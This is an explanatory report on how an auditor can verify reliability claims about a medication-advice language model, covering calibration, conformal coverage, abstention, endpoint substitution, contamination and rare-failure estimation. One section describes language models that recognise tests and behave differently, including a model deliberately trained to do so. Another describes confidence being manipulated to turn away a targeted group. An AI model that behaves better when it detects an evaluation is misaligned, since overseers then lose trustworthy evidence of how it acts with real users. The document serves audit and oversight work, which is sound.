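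If a model answers a patient's question with "400 mg" eight times out of ten, the agreement score is 0.8. Someone has to decide which answers match, since "400 mg" and "two 200 mg tablets" are the same dose. Agreement also can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 scores about 0.68. This score partly measures wording. The model splits probability between "400 mg" and "400 milligrams" even though either would be correct, and long answers score lower than short ones because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1.

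Building a probe requires graded answers as well as activations. The builder runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations, and fits a classifier, often a weighted sum, that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Log-probabilities have become harder to get. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, OpenAI returned up to 20 alternatives per token for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew log-probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 (23%) of 710 working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. Developers have reason to be cautious because log-probabilities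 can leak information about a model. Regulators will therefore often need a special arrangement even for grey-box access.

### Whether deeper access gives better scores

Researchers long preferred log-probabilities to stated confidence, which tended to be too high and to cluster on round numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In those tests, probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, and a score based on output probabilities also did much better than stated confidence.

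Hsiao found that the preference for log-probabilities no longer holds for some newer models. Four GPT models judged machine-written summaries, and Hsiao compared their scores with experts' ratings. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, scores based on stated confidence agreed increasingly well with the experts' ratings, while agreement for scores based on log-probabilities rose and fell. In the GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better on the more subjective judgements. The study covers only one company's models and one kind of task, and judging a summary is rather different from recommending a dose. But it suggests that a regulator shouldn't write a preference for log-probabilities into a rule.

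The best recent result for white-box access comes from Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained probes on the activations of a model that forecasts real-world events, and the probes had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence. The same was true of probes on two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

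That comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on graded answers. An auditor with the same graded answers could correct the stated confidence directly, without access to activations. For instance, if answers given at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, the auditor could read "90%" as "70%". This would fix the calibration but not the ranking of answers, so AUROC is a fairer test of what activations add. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained separate language models on other models' questions and graded answers. These reached an ECE below 3 points without using the other models' activations.

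Log-probabilities are a harder baseline for probes to beat. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two on models that write code. On one model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, and a score based on output probabilities had 0.838. On another, the probe did worse, with 0.677 against 0.703.

Probes do worst on questions unlike their training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and measured how well each one picked out poor answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a good probe scored 0.63 when trained on questions from the same dataset as the test, but 0.32 when trained on a single dataset for a different task. The answer's log-probability, which requires no training, scored 0.57.

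For long answers, by contrast, the log-probability score was no better than chance, while the same type of probe reached 0.32 on familiar data. Most of that advantage disappeared on new datasets, although the drop was smaller when Stacey and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. So activations can contain information that log-probabilities miss, but a probe may not detect it on the questions people actually ask.

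Broader comparisons haven't found a single best method either. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 methods on four tasks with three open models, all fairly old by now. How methods ranked on one task barely predicted how they ranked on another, with an average correlation between 0.09 and 0.13. In one case, the length of the answer was a better warning sign of an unsupported claim than any confidence method.

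*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the medication model, a comparison of 27 methods on 583 diagnostic cases from three datasets. Some forms of stated confidence did best on the two datasets of conversations between doctors and patients, but did markedly worse than log-probabilities and agreement on the third, which came from medical licensing exams. Ren and colleagues label 16 of the methods white-box, but these mainly use token probabilities, so they would count as grey-box here.

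Deeper access gives better scores mainly when someone trains a probe on graded answers to the same kind of questions. Otherwise the gain is small or unpredictable, and the auditor has to test each method on the specific product.

### The score users see

None of this affects whether claim (b) is true if the claim is about a number the medication model prints beside its answers. A probe might show that the developer could have offered a much better score. That is useful advice, but improving the score is outside the audit, just as redesigning the product would be. A good probe also doesn't make up for a bad printed score, because patients never see the probe.

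The auditor has to test the confidence score in the form users get. Hsiao changed the instructions to warn the model that it had been overconfident in the past and to ask it to argue both sides before answering. On a set of fact-checking tasks, calibration error fell from 9.1 to 3.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.2 to 4.4 for GPT-4.1, with no change to the models. An auditor who queries the underlying model without the product's instructions could therefore pass a badly calibrated product or fail a well-calibrated one.

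Auditors need deeper access when the product uses a score without showing it. The medication model might send every question with a score below 0.8 to a human pharmacist. The auditor can see which questions go to the pharmacist but not their scores, so the developer would have to provide either the scores or the log-probabilities and the formula used to calculate them. If the product shows only "high", "medium" or "low", the developer also has to say what accuracy each word is supposed to mean, because otherwise there's no claim to check.

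### Lists with guaranteed coverage

A developer can support a coverage claim with conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into lists of answers that are mathematically guaranteed to contain the true one at a stated rate. Suppose a patient takes several drugs, exactly one of which interacts with a new prescription. The medication model gives each drug a probability of being the one that interacts, and the developer wants the list to include that drug 95% of the time.

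1. Collect 499 past cases in which the right drug is known. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right drug, so high scores mark the cases where the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 475th as the cutoff. With *m* cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Say the cutoff is 0.92.
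4. For each new patient, list every drug with a score of 0.92 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.08.

The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 500 cases were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the ranking. It lands in the first 475 places with probability 475/500, so

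P(the list contains the right drug) ≥ 1 − α = 95%

This works even for a poor model, which will just produce long lists.

The guarantee holds only on average. It averages over all patients, so coverage could be 97% for adults and far lower for children. It also averages over the calibration data the developer might have collected. With 499 cases, the true coverage of a finished product will usually be between 93% and 97%, depending on which cases the developer happened to collect.

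More seriously, exchangeability can fail without any change in the patients or the model's training. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on four benchmarks. They varied only the model's numerical precision and its temperature, which controls how strongly it favours its most probable outputs. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, average coverage was 90.2%, against a target of 90%, when the calibration settings matched those in use. When they differed, coverage fell to 63.9% on average, and to 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings.

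For example, suppose the medication model gives three drugs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. All three are above the 0.08 cutoff, so they all go on the list. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Now only the first drug stays on the list, so the patient won't see the right one if it was second.

The damage varied a lot. On one of the other benchmarks, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule that predicts which changes do harm. Calibrating separately for every setting and using the most cautious cutoff restored coverage in nearly all cases, but made the lists longer.

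A change in the questions can also break the guarantee. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new questions, and reports better coverage than the standard method when the subject changes. To use a correction like this, the developer needs to know what the new questions look like.

An auditor can measure coverage with black-box access and fresh cases. If 930 lists out of 1,000 contain the right drug, the 95% confidence interval is about 91.4% to 94.6%, so a claim of 95% coverage fails. The developer may still have followed every step correctly and been unlucky with its calibration data. Passing this test would not be enough to verify an advertised guarantee, because the test covers only the cases in the sample.

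To check the guarantee, the auditor needs the calibration data, including the scores, dates and settings. The auditor can then recompute the cutoff and check that the developer didn't drop awkward cases or calibrate on questions the model saw in training. The auditor also needs recent usage logs and a record of changes to the settings, to check that new cases resemble the calibration cases. All of this is outside-the-box information. The weights would let the auditor rerun the calibration cases, but wouldn't reveal where those cases came from.

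### Claims about declining to answer

A model can also abstain when it is uncertain, for example by telling the patient to ask a pharmacist. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should refuse to decide. A typical system computes an uncertainty score and answers only if the score is below a threshold.

Abstention makes error rates easy to flatter. With *C* right answers and *E* wrong ones out of *N* questions, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses two measures:

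share answered = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

error rate = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

A model that refuses every question makes no mistakes, and its error rate is undefined. A claim about the error rate therefore means little without the share of questions the model answered. Researchers often call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a list.

A cautious version of the medication model might answer 4,000 out of 10,000 questions and get 4 wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. A bold version might answer 9,000 out of 10,000 and get 45 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. Which version is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses 99, the bold version scores 4,500 and the cautious version 3,600. If each wrong answer loses 199 points, the cautious version scores 3,200 and the bold version zero. The regulator has to decide how much weight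 to give wrong answers, because the test results don't determine it.

To compare how well the models detect their own mistakes, the auditor must hold the share of questions answered constant. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this by adjusting one system's threshold until it answers as many questions as the other. If the threshold is adjustable, an auditor can plot a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate at every share answered.

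The choice of confidence score can greatly change how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for the same 7-billion-parameter model on science questions: the average log-probability of the answer, and the model's own check of whether the answer was right. With the error rate held to 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the average log-probability and 46.3% using the self-check. A developer could truthfully advertise "90% accurate when it answers" in both cases. The self-check's advantage over the average log-probability was much smaller on a second benchmark, where the total log-probability did better than the self-check.

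Black-box access is enough to measure the error rate and the share of questions the model answers, provided the auditor counts every refusal and uses a realistic mix of questions. The auditor also needs a rule for counting hedged answers, such as a dose followed by "but check with your doctor". Refusals make the test longer if claim (a) covers only the questions the model answers. If the model answers 40% of questions, the auditor has to ask about 7,500 to get the 3,000 answers the claim requires.

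It also matters whose questions the model declines. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) showed that a company can deliberately make a model unsure about a chosen group, then use that uncertainty to justify turning those people away. In one experiment, the researchers lowered a loan model's confidence for applicants under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted to pay for home improvements. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points at the confidence level where the targeted applicants ended up.

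The proposed remedy is a calibration test with a cryptographic proof that the scores come from the company's model, which the auditor never sees. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model and 333 seconds per image for a model that estimates age from faces, so it would be much harder to produce for a large language model. Even with the proof, the test works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group, which a company hiding discrimination won't identify.

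## Whether test results describe the model people use

Suppose the medication model answers 3,000 realistic questions without a mistake. That supports claim (a), that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, only if patients get the same model and it works the same way for them. The result can mislead if the company gives patients a different model, has trained the tested model on the test questions, or has published only its best result, or if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

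### Comparing two endpoints

Customers' software sends its queries to an address called an endpoint. Two endpoints can use the same model name but run different models. A company might, for instance, save money by running a quantized version of a model, with its weights stored at lower precision, under the original name.

To tell whether two endpoints serve the same model, an auditor needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Checking for identical answers doesn't work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial endpoints with the researchers' own copies of two open models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with random sampling turned off, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

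Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, recommend a test based on how often answers have the same token in the same position. For a single question about the medication model, it would work like this:

1. Ask the question ten times at a trusted reference endpoint and ten times at the endpoint patients use.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Say two reference answers match in 60% of positions on average, two patient answers in 64%, and one of each in 50%.
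3. Compute the distance between the endpoints, 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. If both ran the same model with the same settings, it would be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the 20 answers into two random groups of ten and compute the distance again, a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.24 or more, conclude that the endpoints differ.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical signature). It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models but often missed the mildest quantization. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

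An endpoint can have a different output distribution from the tested model without being less reliable. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' distributions was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. An auditor who finds a difference should therefore repeat the reliability test before concluding that the claim is false.

The test also works poorly when a company substitutes only some answers. Cai and colleagues found that the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers. Benchmarks didn't help much either, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its quantized version scored 77.8%. That 0.4-point difference hardly matters to most users, but claim (a) allows only 0.1 percentage points of error in total.

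Substitution is harder to detect because honest companies can run the same model with different settings, such as temperature. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model. It adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, as a change of temperature would, then counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Two earlier tests that also allowed for honest differences in settings detected nothing on short answers. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one condition, where the substitute was an older release of the same model.

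A change of settings can matter as much as a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time, a large change in reasoning effort (which controls how long a model works before answering) 61% of the time, and a slight change of temperature 8% of the time. The reasoning-effort flags are false alarms for someone checking who made the model, but useful warnings for someone checking claim (a).

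Some substitutions are crude enough to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google's official service, but about 37% through the resellers. A hospital that bought the medication model from such a reseller could not rely on an audit of the original.

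All these tests compare the endpoint with a reference. Anyone can download an open model's weights to use as the reference, but the medication model's developer would have to supply one. *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only answers saved from the day of the audit, so black-box access is enough if the auditor saves them. Stronger guarantees, such as a cryptographic proof of which model ran, need the developer's cooperation.

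The simplest protection is to run the reliability test on the product patients actually use. Suppose the real model gets 0.05% of answers wrong, and the company secretly sends a fifth of questions to a cheaper one that gets 1% wrong. The failure rate is then

0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.24%

and the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row is less than 1 in 1,000. The auditor would reject claim (a) without ever learning that there were two models. This works only if the company treats the auditor's questions like everyone else's, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts and not a special endpoint.

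### Changes after release

Even if the auditor tests the right product, the company may change it the next day. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation before release, and they recommend giving evaluators continued access to a fixed version. A fixed version lets other people repeat the test, but the auditor also has to find out when the public version starts to differ from it.

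Monitoring for changes is cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x" every hour and records the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. A sustained shift in their averages suggests something has changed. This would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked four companies what had happened, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

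*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that doesn't need log-probabilities. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. At a temperature of zero, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives only one of the two tokens.

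If a model is equally likely to give either of two replies to a prompt, the chance of three identical replies in a row is 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. The chance of this happening on all five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who sees it has good evidence of a change after 15 short queries. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One company confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected customers from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

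These monitors would miss changes in the product built around a model. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep messages short. None of this affected the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the same models, so an auditor who monitored only the API would not have detected the problem.

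Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first either, and users' complaints exposed them. The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that an earlier episode, in August and September 2025, also went unnoticed inside the company for too long. One cause was that some requests went to the wrong servers. Chauvin and colleagues note that, at its worst, the trouble affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

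An auditor can catch problems like these by regularly grading a sample of real answers. Suppose pharmacists check 100 of the medication model's answers a week. If the failure rate jumps from 0.1% to 2%, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer in the first week. A rise to 0.3% is much harder to spot. After 30 weeks, they would expect nine wrong answers instead of three, and a test with a false-alarm rate below 5% would detect the rise about 79% of the time. By then, the model would have spent more than six months giving three times as many wrong answers as the claim allows.

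Continuous sampling works well for detecting large failures but is slow to detect small ones. A lightweight change monitor can tell the auditor when to run a full test, instead of waiting for mistakes to accumulate. The developer's own dated record of every change to the model, instructions, filters and settings is a better source of that information. Usage logs can show whether patients have started asking different questions, which neither the monitor nor the record can.

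### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers from a published test. A model can then score well by reproducing those answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

Suppose 900 of the auditor's 3,000 questions were in the medication model's training data, and the model would get all of those right regardless. Only the other 2,100 would then test how it does on new questions. If the model makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/2,100, or 1 in 700, so the test no longer supports claim (a). If all 3,000 had been in the training data, the auditor would have learned almost nothing about how the model does on new questions.

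Training on similar questions can also inflate a score, even if none of the test questions leak. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, the model-comparison site, and tested them on ArenaHard, which is built from the same kind of questions. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Such training is legitimate in itself, since a developer should train the medication model on questions like those patients ask, but presenting the score as evidence about other kinds of question is misleading.

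With black-box access, an auditor can look for contamination by comparing the model's results on published questions with its results on new ones of the same kind. If the model gets 2 out of 2,000 published questions wrong and 12 out of 2,000 new ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could harder new questions. The auditor can base the verdict on the new questions alone without determining the cause.

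A company that runs its own model can keep every prompt an auditor sends, and Singh and colleagues point out that developers collect useful data from Chatbot Arena this way. If the company trains on those prompts, a second audit of the medication model that reuses them will be easier to pass than the first. An auditor therefore has to replace the questions after each test, or get an enforceable promise that the company will delete them and not train on them.

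To check a developer's claim that its own test questions were "never seen", an auditor needs access to the training data, but not necessarily a copy. One option Charnock and colleagues list is "controlled querying" of datasets, which would let the auditor search for test questions without taking the data away. A search for exact wording would miss translations and paraphrases, so finding no matches is weaker evidence than a good result on fresh questions. The developer should also say how it filtered the data and whether it generated any practice questions from the test.

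### Reporting only the best result

Suppose the medication model fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, so that claim (a) is just barely false. It has a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake. If the developer repeats the test 20 times with different questions, the chance of at least one perfect run is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer can then truthfully publish a perfect score on 3,000 questions. Readers couldn't tell from the published result that there were 19 other attempts. The same thing happens if the developer tests 20 slightly different versions of the model and releases the one that did best.

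Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before the release of Llama 4. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. These are only two comparisons, and the gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score. But a developer who can choose the higher score benefits from that error. If 27 identical copies each had a margin that wide, the highest score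 would be about 20 points too high on average.

Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained about how the site treated its models. This is a reason to treat their account of the site's motives with some caution, but it doesn't affect the statistical argument.

A black-box test removes the effect of this selection if the auditor chooses new questions and tests the released version once, however many times the developer tried beforehand. A developer could still hire five auditors and publish only the most favourable report, so either the auditors need the right to publish whatever they find or the regulator needs to receive every report.

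A regulator with only black-box access can't tell how many tests the developer ran, which matters whenever it relies on the developer's own results. To find out, the auditor needs a complete list of runs, including abandoned ones, with the version, settings and item-level records for each. The list is more convincing if the developer registers each test before running it, as drug companies often do with trials. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions each company can test at once, for example to three. For a reliability audit, publishing every score matters more, because a regulator can correct for 20 attempts if it knows about all of them.

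### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure how reliably leading models do this and how easy each test is to recognise. Recognition is harmless if the model behaves the same either way, so an auditor mainly needs to know whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

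The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Evaluators still take the possibility seriously. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

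Most of this research concerns deception and other misbehaviour, and it may not carry over to whether a model gets a dose right. The closest evidence comes from the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that models tended to reason longer and answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but longer reasoning generally improves answers, and claim (a) allows so few errors that even a small improvement during tests could change the verdict.

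An auditor with black-box access can reduce the risk by making the test look like ordinary use, with patients' own wording and normal accounts, but it's hard to be sure that this has worked. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person asking, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer ones. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model didn't recognise it.

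Usage logs offer a better check than only putting old questions to the model again. The auditor can grade the answers the model originally gave to patients, when there was no test to recognise. If the failure rate is clearly higher in the logs than in the test, the test result is unreliable, whatever the cause. The auditor should compare answers from the same version of the product.

Experts disagree about how much sampling of this kind can achieve. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that sampling doesn't let people anticipate new problems before they happen. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. Claim (a) is about the average answer patients receive, so a random sample is the right evidence. A sample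 may not be enough to verify claim (c), that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose, because the logs might contain no example of the question that would cause an overdose.

Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts of the developer's own tests can also help evaluators distinguish genuinely good behaviour from memorised answers or recognition of the test. White-box access allows a more direct experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew how the behaviour differed because they had trained the model that way, whereas an auditor of the medication model would first have to find out whether there was a difference.

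## What probabilities, activations and weights add

An auditor with black-box access learns from each answer only whether the medication model was right that time. The model's probabilities also show how close it came to answering differently. An auditor who can see them may need far fewer questions to measure the same failure rate, though how many fewer depends on what causes the mistakes.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

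Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gives the right letter a probability of 0.97. A black-box auditor would have to repeat the question hundreds of times to measure the 3% chance of a mistake, while a grey-box auditor can read it from one query. Averaging this chance over many questions gives the failure rate without the random variation in which letter the model picks.

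Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Reading probabilities removes the variance within each question but leaves the variance between questions. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the variance is 1/6 within questions and 1/12 between them, so reading probabilities removes two thirds of the total. Repeating each question and averaging the results approaches the same reduction as the number of repeats grows. Six answers per question remove five ninths of the variance, but someone has to grade them all.

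Failures are much rarer under claim (a), which allows fewer than 1 wrong answer in 1,000. Here are three versions of the medication model, each wrong exactly 0.1% of the time and tested on 3,000 questions:

| Source of the wrong answers | Standard error from counting | Standard error from reading probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer | 0.058 points | 0 |
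| 1% of questions have a 10% chance of a wrong answer | 0.058 points | 0.018 points |
| 0.1% of questions always get a wrong answer | 0.058 points | 0.058 points |

In the middle row, access to log-probabilities helps the auditor as much as asking ten times as many questions. In the last row it adds nothing, because the auditor still has to find the bad questions by chance.

The gain is more dependable when an auditor compares two versions of a model, for instance to see if an update made it worse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, the variance within questions usually exceeds the variance between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging out the variance within questions cut the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

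Miller's shortcut works only if the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise the chance of a wrong answer depends on every line of reasoning the model might have followed, and the auditor can't add those up. Free text causes a similar problem, because a model can recommend an overdose in countless different wordings. The probabilities a company returns for the same query can also change because of differences in how servers batch and round their calculations, according to *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026).

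Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in a model's answers, because this can change the score. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true/false questions, it would score 67% on average in normal use but 75% at a temperature of zero.

### Rare answers to a known question

Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model on the openings of past conversations, and gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including the failure.

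Importance sampling can measure such rates with far fewer answers. Suppose a particular question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an overdose. An auditor who just repeated it would need about a million answers to see ten overdoses. Instead, the auditor can:

1. Make a modified copy of the model that recommends overdoses often, say 10% of the time.
2. Collect 1,000 answers from the copy. About 100 will be overdoses.
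3. For each overdose, divide the probability that the original model would write that answer by the probability that the copy would. Say the result is 1/10,000 each time.
4. Add up the results and divide by the number of answers: 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000.

Step 3 corrects for the copy's higher failure rate. The estimate is then exactly right on average, provided the copy can produce every failure the original can.

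*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) made its copies of each model by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it writes. The paper tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across the paper's experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures in ordinary answers. It also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest.

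Steering requires white-box access. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. When another model paraphrased the requests, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed greatly. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. To check claim (a) this way, an auditor would have to average over the wordings patients use, which again requires the developer's logs.

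Another way to make failures common is to exaggerate the difference between two versions of a model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model before and after training meant to make it safer. They compute how much the training changed each token's log-probability, then push in the opposite direction:

log *p*_α = log *p*_before + α (log *p*_before − log *p*_after) + a constant

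Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values bring back the behaviour that the training suppressed.

Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model trained to write code that compares secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Directly measuring the failure rates before and after training took a few hundred thousand answers. With α at 4.5, 124 out of 1,024 answers failed. The logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α, so they could extrapolate back to the real models. They estimated the slope from the token probabilities of the failed answers.

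Across 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. This is accurate enough to distinguish a model that fails 1 time in 100,000 from one that fails 1 time in 1,000. It wouldn't settle claim (a) for a model with an estimated failure rate of 0.05%, because the true rate could be 0.15%.

The study also shows how importance sampling can go wrong. On one programming task, the amplified model wrote none of the programs that made the real model fail, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. On another target, extrapolation was five times too high, while importance sampling was within about a third of the true value. An auditor with only the amplified sample can't tell which situation applies.

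Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* applies a similar technique to models trained partly on bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers to an unrelated prompt were harmful, and amplification raised that to 1 in 30. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended another small Qwen model with a less safe variant to estimate how often rare harmful behaviour occurs in the original.

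Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs the probability of every possible next token from both versions of the model, but it doesn't need access to the weights. Public services usually return far less than that, so the developer would have to provide special access or run the calculation under the auditor's supervision. The developer would also need to have kept the earlier version.

### Rare questions

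A failure can also be rare because few people ask the question that causes it. Wu and Hilton formalised this problem as estimating the chance that a random input makes a particular token a language model's top choice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested Wu and Hilton's methods on the same data. The true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model.

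Wu and Hilton proposed two approaches. One searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search, as in importance sampling. The other records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the unusual activations that would produce the token.

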